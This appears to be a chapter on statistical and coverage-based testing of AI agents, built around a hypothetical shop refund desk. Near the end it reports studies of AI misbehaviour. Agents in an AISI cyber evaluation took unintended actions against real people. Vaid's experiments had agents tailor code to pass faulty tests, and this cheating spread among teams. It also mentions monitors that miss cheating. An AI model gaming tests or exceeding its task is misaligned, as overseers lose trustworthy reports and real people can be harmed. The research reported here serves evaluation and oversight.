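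Repairs cause a similar problem. If the shop finds three failures, fixes them and reruns the same 3,000 complaints, a clean result shows mainly that the repairs worked. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already adjusted a system to pass the test. The shop needs 3,000 new complaints to claim the bound, and arguably another 3,000 each time the model changes.

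### Failures that cost more

A wider choice of actions usually includes some that can do more damage. Suppose the shop will accept an average loss of one cent per complaint. Desk A's worst mistake is a wrong refund of €100, so it can afford one in 10,000. If desk C can also email the whole customer list, its worst mistake might cost €100,000, and the shop can afford that only once in ten million complaints. By the zero-failure bound:

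clean runs needed = 3 × cost of the failure ÷ acceptable loss per complaint

This gives 30,000 runs for desk A's mistake and 30 million for desk C's. Removing access to the customer list would take much less work than running that many tests.

Kaur also makes the required evidence depend on how bad a mistake would be, but finds a weaker effect. A regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model does harm once in 10,000 trials or once in 20,000. If releasing the more harmful model would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator needs about 46,000 trials without harm. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the regulator needs about 92,000. This tenfold increase only doubles the number of trials because the two harm rates stay fixed. In the shop's calculation, the more serious failure also has to be rarer, which is closer to the choice someone faces when deciding what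 an agent may do.

Heavy use makes rare failures matter even when each one does little harm. A complaints desk that fails once in 10,000 times will fail about 100 times in a million complaints. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will respond to each test query with a particular unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the number of queries rises, and the researchers use that trend to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecast still depends on the test queries resembling the later ones.

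### Whether more autonomy always means more testing

Autonomy and the decision space can change separately, so an increase in autonomy doesn't always call for more tests. If a clerk has to approve or refuse each of desk C's ten steps, the desk's autonomy falls. But each step now has 16 possible results instead of eight, since the clerk can approve or refuse any of the eight actions, and the number of sequences per case rises from 1.07 billion to 16¹⁰, or 1.1 trillion.

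Sparrow and colleagues likewise expect the state space to grow even faster when people and machines share perception, reasoning and the choice of action. Systems also need tests both with and without a person. Porter and colleagues point out that tests in which a person intervenes don't show what the machine can do alone, and tests without a person don't show whether anyone would intervene in time.

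The clerk does change the standard that the agent has to meet. If the shop accepts one uncorrected error in 10,000 complaints and the clerk catches nine errors out of ten, the agent at desk C may err once in 1,000 complaints, and 3,000 clean runs are enough. Without the clerk, the agent needs 30,000 clean runs. Removing the clerk therefore gives the agent more autonomy and requires more testing, although the agent has the same actions to choose from. If the clerk is tired and catches only one error in ten, the shop needs about 27,000 runs, only about 3,000 fewer than with no clerk.

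Porter and colleagues think that testers need fewer direct measurements the better they understand how a system makes its decisions. By this reasoning, even a pressure-activated landmine requires few, although it acts without anyone's approval.

### Testing the task in parts

Porter and colleagues also argue that how much testing a system needs depends on which kind of decision it makes. A system that sets itself sub-goals can be tested in "smaller discrete chunks", while one that only picks the next step, however complicated the task, needs more exhaustive end-to-end testing. This is surprising because the system that sets sub-goals makes an additional kind of decision and so has more autonomy in their sense.

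The arithmetic supports them. Suppose desk C first sets itself the goal of finding out what happened to the parcel, which takes five steps, and then the goal of settling the complaint, which takes another five. Each half has 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences. If the first half always ends in one of three findings (delivered, lost or unclear), the tester has to examine the second half once for each finding:

32,768 + 3 × 32,768 = 131,072

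That is about one eight-thousandth of the 1.07 billion sequences for the undivided task. The reduction depends on the second half using nothing from the first except the finding. If desk C also carries over its notes, or if a rude letter in the first half still affects how it behaves in the second, the number of sequences to test is much closer to the full number.

Porter and colleagues argue that engineers must train systems without sub-goals on a huge number of situations, so testers must explore roughly as many. OpenAI Five, for example, needed the equivalent of 10,000 years of play to learn Dota 2. The argument overstates the testing needed if the tester wants only an overall failure rate. Three hundred random games without a loss would show that the system loses fewer than one game in 100 against similar opponents, however long its training took. The argument is much stronger if the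 tester wants to know where the system is weak, which Porter and colleagues consider the purpose of testing.

Sub-goals are also harder to mark than final results. It is easy to check whether a game ended in a win, but a sensible sub-goal may fail because of poor execution or bad luck, and an early choice can rule out better options that testers never see. Porter and colleagues recommend scoring progress along the way, as American football fans count the yards gained on each play as well as the final result. At the refund desk, a tester would have to judge whether tracing the parcel was a sensible goal when the customer had complained about the colour of a shirt. Testers may need fewer runs in total but have to do more work to mark each one.

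Parts that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined, which the Department of Defense names as a risk of autonomous systems built from several subsystems. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how much can be learned about a whole task from partial tests. They used a published test of whether two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and each model failed all forty attempts.

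Those forty failures establish much less if the agent can save its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues wanted 97.5 per cent confidence that an agent's chance of completing the whole task was at most one in 100. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts at single milestones, and a computer-assisted proof extends it to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts, about 95 per cent fewer, because the agent then needs four successes in total instead of four in a row.

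Both figures also assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed from the positions it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. The partial tests can't check this assumption. For example, a tester who starts the second half of a refund case with a clear note that the parcel is lost won't find out what desk C does with its own note, which might read "probably lost, unless the neighbour has it".

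## What test coverage can and cannot show

When testers can't try every case, they often report their coverage, the share of a stated set of conditions that the tests have exercised:

coverage = listed conditions that the tests exercised ÷ all listed conditions

A coverage percentage depends on the list of cases that someone has written. If the shop's refund desk lists 20 kinds of complaint and tests 18 of them, its coverage is 90 per cent. If the manager then decides that the two untested kinds are too rare to list, coverage rises to 100 per cent without another test. If a clerk then remembers five more kinds, it falls to 78 per cent. A coverage figure is therefore almost useless without its list. Coverage also includes failed tests, so the desk could fail every test and still have full coverage.

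The list can contain very different things, and one test can count towards every kind of coverage in the table.

| Coverage of | What is on the list | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines of the program, or branches where it can go one way or another | The line that refuses late requests |
| Inputs | Values of each factor | An opened box |
| Combinations of inputs | Pairs, triples or larger groups of values | An opened box and a late request |
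| Scenarios | Situations that develop over time | A customer accepts a refund, then asks for a replacement instead |
| Action sequences | Orders in which the system uses its tools | The agent writes to the customer before looking up the order |

### Code coverage for rules, parameters and agents

Refund desk A follows written rules, so its code determines its behaviour. Tests that run every branch try each rule at least once and will reveal most obvious mistakes, but they can miss subtler ones. Suppose the policy allows refunds up to and including day 30, but the programmer wrote "fewer than 30 days". Tests on day 10 and day 40 run both branches and pass, yet desk A wrongly refuses a customer who writes on day 30.

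Mutation testing checks for this weakness. A program plants small errors in the code, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", and the tester counts how many of them make at least one test fail.

Desk B's program multiplies the facts about a request by its fitted parameters, adds up the results and compares the total with two thresholds. One approval, one refusal and one referral to the clerk would probably run every line, giving full code coverage after three of the 366,000 possible requests. The thirty-day limit comes from the parameters, not from any line of code, so the coverage figure can't show whether anyone tested it. Life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict standard of code coverage, but Kuhn explains in *Assured Autonomy* that testers can't use that standard for neural networks.

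Desk C mixes the two designs. Parameters determine its language model's behaviour, but an ordinary program carries out the model's requests. Testers can measure how much of that program they have run. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured this for ten widely used open-source agents. The table covers only code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a requested action and checks whether it is allowed.

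| Agent | Lines the tests ran | Branches the tests ran | Planted errors the tests detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 41% | 34% |

Kimi Code's tests run nearly all of this code but miss 29 per cent of the planted errors. Across the ten agents, about a quarter of the planted errors were in code that the tests ran, yet caused no test to fail.

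Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code and found that half had no test. Policy checks were the best tested, and developers had covered every outcome in half of them, compared with only 18 per cent of decisions about recovering from errors. Policy checks are easier to test because a tester can simulate a yes or no, whereas recovery depends on what the agent has already done. The gap is worrying in an agent that works alone, because nobody is there to notice a failed recovery.

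Xiong and colleagues built a test generator to reach the untested code, and it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. But even full coverage of this code would show little about what the agent chooses to do, because the developers' tests rely heavily on prepared responses in place of a real model.

Researchers once hoped that neuron coverage would be as useful for testing neural networks as code coverage is for testing rules. A neural network consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 950 out of 1,000 neurons do so, coverage is 95 per cent.

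The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak, because a neuron contributes to many answers and a test that activates it once shows little about the other answers. The tester can also raise the coverage figure by lowering the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. Kuhn calls neuron coverage an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy. Researchers also tried "surprise adequacy", which depends on how unusual a test input is compared with the training data, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes both approaches as imperfect and hard to interpret. Kuhn prefers to measure coverage of the inputs directly, which a tester can do regardless of how the system works internally.

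### Every pair of values in 45 tests

Some failures occur only when two conditions are present at once, such as a sale item and a foreign address. Combinatorial testing looks for them by covering many combinations in each test. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) describes an online shop with four factors: login type, member status, discount and shipping. Each has three options, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible orders, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of options.

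The reduction in tests is much greater with more factors. Twenty factors with five values each have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, yet 45 tests can include every pair of values from different factors. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values and each test includes only one of them.

That minimum comes from counting alone, and nobody can reach it with twenty factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 as the smallest possible number for only seven five-valued factors, and twenty factors can't need fewer than seven do. The same counting shows what happens when the tester requires larger groups:

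| Every combination of | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one test | Minimum by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors | 4,750 | 190 | 25 |
| 3 factors | 142,500 | 1,140 | 125 |
| 4 factors | 3,028,125 | 4,845 | 625 |
| All 20 factors | 95 trillion | 1 | 95 trillion |

According to NIST, covering every combination of values for any t factors takes a number of tests roughly proportional to vᵗ × log n, where n is the number of factors and v is the number of values each can take. With five values per factor, moving from pairs to triples therefore multiplies the number of tests by about five, from 45 to a few hundred. The number of tests grows faster with the number of values than with the number of factors. For pairs, doubling the values from five to ten would take about four times as many tests, but doubling the factors from twenty to forty would add only about 23 per cent.

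Covering every four-way combination can take thousands of tests. For twenty factors with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) lists a set of 6,015 tests. A computer may run them quickly, but somebody also has to determine the right answer to each one. At a refund desk, experienced clerks might have to decide how to settle each invented complaint.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

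Testing pairs or triples of factors makes sense only if failures rarely require larger combinations. NIST studied this between 1999 and 2004 by examining failures in several kinds of software. The table, from figures that Bryce and colleagues collected, shows the share of known failures that testing combinations of each size could have triggered.

| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
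|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these studies needed more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but warns that they can't guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs would have missed 38 per cent of the network security failures. The studies also cover only failures that somebody had found. A failure that needs nine conditions at once would seldom occur and might never be recorded.

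Testers of rule-based software can also use the code to check their list. If the tests cover every pair of listed values and part of the program still never runs, either that part needs three or more conditions together or the list is incomplete. For example, desk A might have a rule about gift cards when the tester's list doesn't include them. This check would not work on desk B, because its few lines of code all run even when the list is incomplete.

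The six-factor limit may well not hold for learned systems. Programmers usually write conditions with only a few terms, which probably explains much of the pattern, but a neural network can combine hundreds of inputs in one calculation. The tester also has to divide continuous factors into a limited set of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. For desk A, the tester can divide prices at the €100 limit in the rules. Nobody knows in advance where desk B's answers change, so the range "under €100" may contain requests that desk B treats quite differently.

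*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with a learned object detector. The researchers chose test images by labelled properties, such as whether the people in them were children, and compared sets that covered two-way, three-way and four-way combinations of those properties. The results did not match the developer's own quality measures, and the researchers concluded that such testing would "never" reproduce them for learned systems. An experiment on one detector is weak evidence for "never", but a plausible reason for the mismatch is that two images with identical labels can still differ in ways that affect the detector's output, so passing on one doesn't imply passing on the other.

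Combinations of feature values may be more useful for comparing data sets. Kuhn describes models that detect aeroplanes in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse in the south. Researchers divided each of twelve image features into three ranges and compared which pairs of values occurred in each set. They found that 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while 2 per cent of the pairs in the southern images never occurred in the northern ones.

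This is a single case, and the link between coverage and performance isn't always so clear. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that an uneven spread of data could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding more data didn't necessarily help.

### Scenarios instead of miles

A self-driving car can cover a million miles of quiet motorway without meeting a child who steps out from behind a van. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes driving on public roads as necessary but argues that it doesn't effectively cover rare incidents in complex situations. Testers can create those situations deliberately, in simulation or on a closed course. Their test scenarios then need to cover both fixed features, such as the road layout, and the movements of other vehicles and people.

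Testing a car on difficult scenarios is a good way to look for failures, but those scenarios aren't a random sample of normal driving. Estimating how often the car crashes in ordinary use still requires data from miles driven.

The choice of scenarios matters more than their number. If another vehicle cuts in so late that no car could stop, a crash shows nothing about the autopilot. Li and colleagues found that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so fail cars unfairly. A scenario can also be too easy. If a car reaches a traffic light while it is green and can carry straight on, it will pass the test whether it was watching the light or driving recklessly. The tester could then record traffic lights as covered after learning almost nothing about how the car responds to them.

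Testers also have to generalize from one successful test to many cases they haven't tested. If an autopilot completes a turn safely, testers usually assume that it would also do so if the test began halfway through. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy. Testers assume rationality too, meaning that an autopilot that passes a hard version of a test will pass the easier versions. Most of the eight openly available autopilots that Li and colleagues tested lacked these properties. Li and colleagues conclude that testers can't yet obtain strong guarantees about essential autopilot properties, and recommend that developers design for determinacy and rationality from the start.

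### Sequences of an agent's actions

Language-model agents make the list harder to write because they choose their own steps. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five coverage fractions, for tools, paths, states, boundaries and models. Tool coverage is the simplest. If an agent has ten tools and its tests trigger three, its tool coverage is 0.30. Refund desk C has only three tools, so one ordinary complaint could bring its tool coverage to 1.00. Tool coverage doesn't reflect how the agent uses a tool, so a single €5 payment counts as much as fifty varied ones.

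Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, look at the order of tool use instead. They used an existing benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark's creators had written each customer's story first and then worked out which tools would solve it, which tended to produce similar tool sequences. Keren and colleagues reversed this process. They generated 2,000 tool sequences for each business, selected 50 or 114 per business that differed from one another, and had a language model write a customer's story around each.

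One of Keren and colleagues' measures is the share of short runs of tools that are distinct. For example, the sequence "look up, write, look up, write, pay" contains four runs of two tools. "Look up, write" occurs twice, so three of the four are distinct, and the share is 0.75. They averaged this share over runs of two to six tools, and the new tasks raised the average by up to 111 per cent.

This measures variety rather than coverage in the strict sense, because it divides by the number of runs in the tests themselves. A benchmark with a single task, "look up, write, pay", would get a perfect score. An alternative is to divide by all possible sequences. If only the choice of tool counts, desk C has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten steps, but most make no sense. When Keren and colleagues combined airline tools at random, a language model judged only 6.7 per cent of the sequences plausible.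 Leaving out the implausible sequences makes the list manageable but also excludes some of what a malfunctioning agent might do, such as paying the same customer twice.

Agents did worse on the new tasks. With the same simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in the shop fell from 88 to 44 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 67 to 54. Most of the fall could be due to added difficulty rather than to weaknesses that went undetected because the old tests covered too few sequences. Keren and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer customers and misleading records. In a separate comparison, those changes alone lowered success rates by 36 to 55 per cent while the required sequences stayed the same.

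There is still no accepted standard for how many sequences are enough. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists coverage criteria for sequences as an open problem, along with defining which sequences are acceptable. It adds that developers often inspect an agent's steps while debugging but rarely turn those inspections into repeatable tests.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that recent researchers have largely given up on covering all possible actions. They ask instead whether tests have exercised the agent's declared workflow, its rules for using tools and its restrictions, under realistic conditions. This is much more practical for desk C. If the shop has ten rules, the tester can write two cases for each, one in which the rule is easy to follow and one in which the customer pushes the agent to break it, for a total of twenty.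 For the €200 limit on refunds, the second case could be a furious customer with a €260 coat, since a complaint about a €40 shirt wouldn't reach the limit.

### What a tester can say with a coverage figure

Suppose a tester describes complaints by twenty factors with five values each, runs 45 tests that together include every pair of values, and gets the right result every time. If the system is rule-based and always treats the same input the same way, the tester can say that no single listed value or pair of values is enough to cause a failure. The system could still have failures that require three values together or depend on something missing from the list.

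For desk C, the tester can say only that the agent handled each of the 45 complaints correctly once. It might act differently on a second attempt, or when another customer describes the same facts in different words. Running each complaint ten times would show how consistent the agent is on those complaints, but it would not increase coverage.

Neither result gives a failure rate. The tester chose the 45 complaints to spread the values evenly, so a combination that makes up half of the shop's real complaints might appear in only one test. Even if the complaints were a random sample of the shop's work, the zero-failure bound would only put the rate below about 7 per cent.

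The tester can be much more definite about what the tests left out. The Department of Defense warns that systems with black-box components have unknown performance in untested scenarios, and Kuhn recommends looking for problems in the untested combinations. If the tester reports that no test combined a gift with a foreign address, the shop's manager can send complaints of that kind to a clerk until somebody has tested them. A report that the tests covered 96 per cent of pairs gives the manager little to act on.

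## How blind spots are found

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a system fails and neither it nor its testers predict the failure. It is more dangerous than a known weakness because nobody has thought to send those cases to a person.

A test list contains only the conditions someone thought of, and each new action a system can take makes more conditions matter. While desk C, the shop's language-model refund agent, can only look up orders, it doesn't matter that a married couple share an email address. Once the agent can write letters, it may tell the wife about a necklace her husband has just bought her. The agent's letters and promises also lead to complaints unlike any in the clerks' old files.

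Sparrow and colleagues point out that human common sense used to prevent many such failures without anyone listing them. They add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. Twenty copies of desk C might all reveal the necklace, whereas twenty clerks have different blind spots, so one may notice what another misses.

### Situations that look the same to the machine

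*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to predict a machine's blind spots by comparing it with an expert. In one example, a car learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. Its software represents a real street the same way whether or not an ambulance is there, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in the same simulator can't fix this.

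Let s be a situation as the machine represents it, and let π(s) be the action it has learned to take there. Several real situations may correspond to s, and s is a blind spot if π(s) is unacceptable in at least one of them. Refund desk B has such a blind spot because it receives only the price and the number of days since the purchase. It gives the same answer for a €60 shirt on day 12 whether the shirt arrived torn or the customer has worn it to a wedding.

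The method needs an expert who can see what the machine can't. The expert either demonstrates the task, so that the machine can compare the expert's actions with its own choices, or watches the machine and corrects it.

One unacceptable action is enough to show that s is a blind spot, but s may still be unsafe after a hundred acceptable ones, because the next street may have an ambulance in it. The machine can also differ from the expert without making a mistake. A clerk might refund a broken cup where desk C would send a new one, and the customer might be happy with either. A statistical procedure therefore estimates how reliable the evidence is and combines it to classify each situation as a blind spot or safe. Another program learns which visible features go with blind spots and predicts them in situations the expert never reached. In use, the machine asks for help wherever the predicted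 risk is high enough.

The prediction works only if the feature the system can't detect is linked to one it can. Ambulances tend to be large, so a system that can't recognise them could still learn to request help near large vehicles. If ambulances looked like ordinary cars, the system would have no cue to learn from.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, with a trained program as the expert. In one game, the machine moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained with only good fruit, but the "real" version also contains bad fruit, which the machine can't tell from good. The table shows how well the method predicted blind spots in situations the expert's feedback hadn't covered. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots found with the share of warnings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. A strict expert accepts only the best action, while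 a lenient one accepts any action that isn't seriously bad.

| Source of the evidence | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judges the machine's choices in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Expert watches the machine and corrects it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Expert demonstrates the task | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Expert demonstrates, then judges the choices that differed | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Random situations give by far the best results, but people don't normally teach that way. Demonstrations do badly with a lenient expert because a good player moves away from bad fruit immediately, so the record doesn't show what happens near it. The machine heads for every fruit, so it soon ends up near bad ones. Similarly, an experienced clerk's files may contain few furious customers because the clerk rarely angers anyone.

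In the other game, with the lenient expert, a machine that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. A machine using a model learned from corrections scored −125 and asked 14 per cent of the time. One using a model learned from demonstrations and a later review scored −373, worse than never asking, because the early situations that led into danger had been marked as acceptable in the review. So a shop that corrects desk C as it works will probably learn more than one that compares it with a clerk's best cases, but it has to pay someone to watch the desk.

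### Doubts about the expert

Experts also have blind spots. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) estimated the blind spots of both the person and the machine, and used the estimates to manage hand-overs between them. People can misjudge which examples a machine needs. In the navigation experiments of *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), participants used their limited demonstrations on similar scenarios and neglected those that were hard for the machine.

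*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a method in which the machine chooses when to ask an expert for help. The paper measures progress by the share of safety-critical situations in which the machine's action differs from the expert's, and this share fell faster than with two earlier methods for choosing when to ask. But a machine asks for help only when it detects some sign that it could be wrong, and a car that can't distinguish an ambulance from empty road may not detect one.

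Random mistakes can also look like blind spots. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a simulated agent that couldn't tell red from green. A program inferred this from the agent's behaviour. But when the agent acted with 30 per cent random noise, a version that didn't account for noise also inferred blind spots that the agent didn't have.

*SkillMentor* (2026) uses a language model, the mentor, to find the blind spots of language-model agents. The mentor explores a copy of the agent's working environment, is penalized for revisiting places, and writes a batch of tasks based on what it finds. The task that reveals the largest gap is then used to teach the agent a new skill. This probably costs less than a clerk's time, but a mentor similar to the agent might share its blind spots and miss the problem with the letter about the necklace.

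### Searching for unusual results and sudden changes

If testers have a good simulation, a program can choose the tests. The Department of Defense recommends searching for outliers, results far from the usual ones. If desk C settles a complaint in six steps on average, with a standard deviation of two, a run of 14 steps is four standard deviations above that and worth reading. The program can also search for boundaries, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

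Suppose desk B approves a request for €80 and refuses an otherwise identical one for €160. The program tries €120, then €100 or €140 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the gap. Seven tests are enough to find the limit to the nearest euro, whereas trying every price in between would take 79. The tester can then ask whether anyone intended a limit there.

This kind of search works even on software whose inner workings nobody understands, and it shows testers which cases to repeat in the real world. But it can miss errors confined to a narrow range. If desk B approves requests for €80 and €160 but refuses everything from €99 to €101, the two starting answers agree, so the program doesn't search between them.

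A more serious limitation is that many blind spots have no boundary. The car drives on in the same way whether or not there is an ambulance, so its output is neither unusual nor changing. Because a boundary search looks for similar cases that a system treats differently, it can't reveal that the system fails to tell different cases apart. The method also needs a sufficiently representative simulation, as the Department of Defense acknowledges, so it can't test how the car responds to ambulances if the simulator doesn't include them.

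### Building a model of how the system decides

Porter and colleagues think testers should look for any behaviour they didn't predict, not only bad behaviour. They propose that testers build a model of how the system makes decisions, showing which information changes its behaviour and how. With a sound model, a tester can infer what the system will do in untested cases, as anyone can with a pressure-activated landmine.

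How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design. They can read a rule-based system's decision process from its program. With a neural network, they have to vary the inputs systematically and record which ones change the output. If a system consists of several networks with known functions, testers can feed artificial data to one network, then to two in sequence, and so on.

Before spending money on full tests, testers should ask whether the system's way of deciding could work at all. For example, they can predict without a road test that a car that finds the edge of the road by its painted line will fail on gravel. If the approach seems reasonable, they use their model of the system to predict its behaviour in new cases and check the predictions in simulation and then in the real world. A wrong prediction usually means that they need to revise the model, but they first have to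 rule out other causes, such as a broken sensor.

A self-driving car trained on roads with raised edges, such as kerbs, may learn to detect the edge of the road by the rise in the ground. It will pass every test in that area, but it will drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. Porter and colleagues stress that the car decides the same way in both places, and that the testers were wrong about how it decides.

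Desk C could have a similar flaw. Suppose it pays for a broken cup whenever the customer attaches a photograph, but the tester believes the desk examines the damage. In the old files, nearly every photograph shows a broken cup, so both explanations predict the same payments. Another thousand old cases would hardly help the tester tell which explanation is right, but one complaint with a photograph of an undamaged cup might be enough.

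An unexpectedly good result should worry the tester as much as an unexpectedly bad one, because both show that the tester's model of the system is wrong. Predictable bad behaviour is easier to manage. If desk C always misjudges photographs, the shop can send every complaint with a photograph to a clerk.

This is the most promising approach for untested cases, but it depends on having a good model. Porter and colleagues reported in 2020 that linking parts of a neural network to features of its surroundings took a great deal of labour and had mixed success. Commercial secrecy can also keep testers from building a model. If testers use simulations, they can't check that a simulation includes every important factor until they know which factors are important. The Department of Defense suggests building tools into the system that record what it perceived and how it chose, but warns that the records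 may not be enough to explain AI components.

### Watching the system in use

Some failures appear only once a system serves real customers. The Department of Defense recommends "runtime assurance", in which a program with predictable behaviour monitors the system continuously and can switch it to a safe state. Such a program could stop desk C whenever it was about to refund the same order twice. It would catch double refunds even when no tester had imagined their cause.

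It would miss failures that break none of its rules. If desk C wrongly refuses a customer, the customer may shop elsewhere, and nothing in the log will look unusual. The Department also considers defining the limits of safe behaviour and checking them in real time to be a significant challenge.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, studies how to monitor more capable agents. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor can detect, but describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI treats the results from its own monitor for cheating in test runs as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. The researchers checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand, but this can't show how well it detects kinds of cheating that nobody has found.

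Monitoring may reveal a blind spot only after the system has begun to do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people that was unintended and outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring.

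### Estimating how much remains unseen

None of these methods shows how much of a system's future work will be of a kind that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing rule, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates this from a log of past runs. The manager sorts the runs into types and counts those that are the only example of their type:

chance that the next run is of a new type ≈ runs that are the only example of their type ÷ all runs

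If 40 of 2,000 logged runs are the only examples of their type, the chance is about 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2 per cent.

Had it come last, a run picked at random from the 2,000 would have been of a new type only if no other run shared its type. That is true of 40 of the 2,000 runs, or 2%. The next run is in nearly the same position, with 2,000 runs before it instead of 1,999, so its chance of being of a new type is also about 2%.

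If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the work, the expected number of types that appear exactly once in n runs is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a run belongs to a type absent from the other n − 1 runs.

The rule assumes that past and future runs come independently from the same mix of work. If every customer with an odd problem writes twice, each odd type appears at least twice, and the estimate falls to zero. If the shop starts selling bicycles or replaces the model behind desk C, the old log becomes a poor guide to future runs. The rule suits records of use better than tests, because someone chose the test cases. Sparrow and colleagues object to sampling on the grounds that nobody knows which situations to sample from, and that objection applies here too.

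The estimate also depends on how the manager defines a type. If the only types are late, damaged and wrong items, there will probably be no single examples, and the estimate will be zero. If every difference in wording creates a new type, nearly all 2,000 runs will be single examples, and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. The manager should set the categories before counting, and make them narrow enough that desk C is likely to treat all the complaints in one category alike.

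Desk C may handle a new type of case correctly, such as its first complaint about a left-handed teapot. If four of the 40 single examples went wrong, then by the same reasoning the chance that the next run is both new and a failure is about 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2 per cent, though four cases are too few for a precise figure.

If the manager has checked all 2,000 outcomes and found no failures, the zero-failure bound puts the overall failure rate below about 0.15 per cent, including failures on new types. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful when nobody has had time to check the outcomes, because sorting complaints by type usually takes less work than deciding whether each one ended correctly. At 500 complaints a week, a 2 per cent chance that a complaint is of a new type means about ten such complaints in the first week, few enough for a clerk to read them all.

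### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

An agent that does well when tested alone can behave differently among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

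Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents with the same underlying model into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, where any code that had passed the visible tests was automatically labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

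That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. The same model cheated in 44 per cent of cases when it could see none and in 96 per cent when it could see one. Even 44 per cent is far above 7 per cent, and a single sentence in the team instructions, that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, may explain much of the difference. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated.

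Other models reacted differently. Showing GPT-4.1 one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

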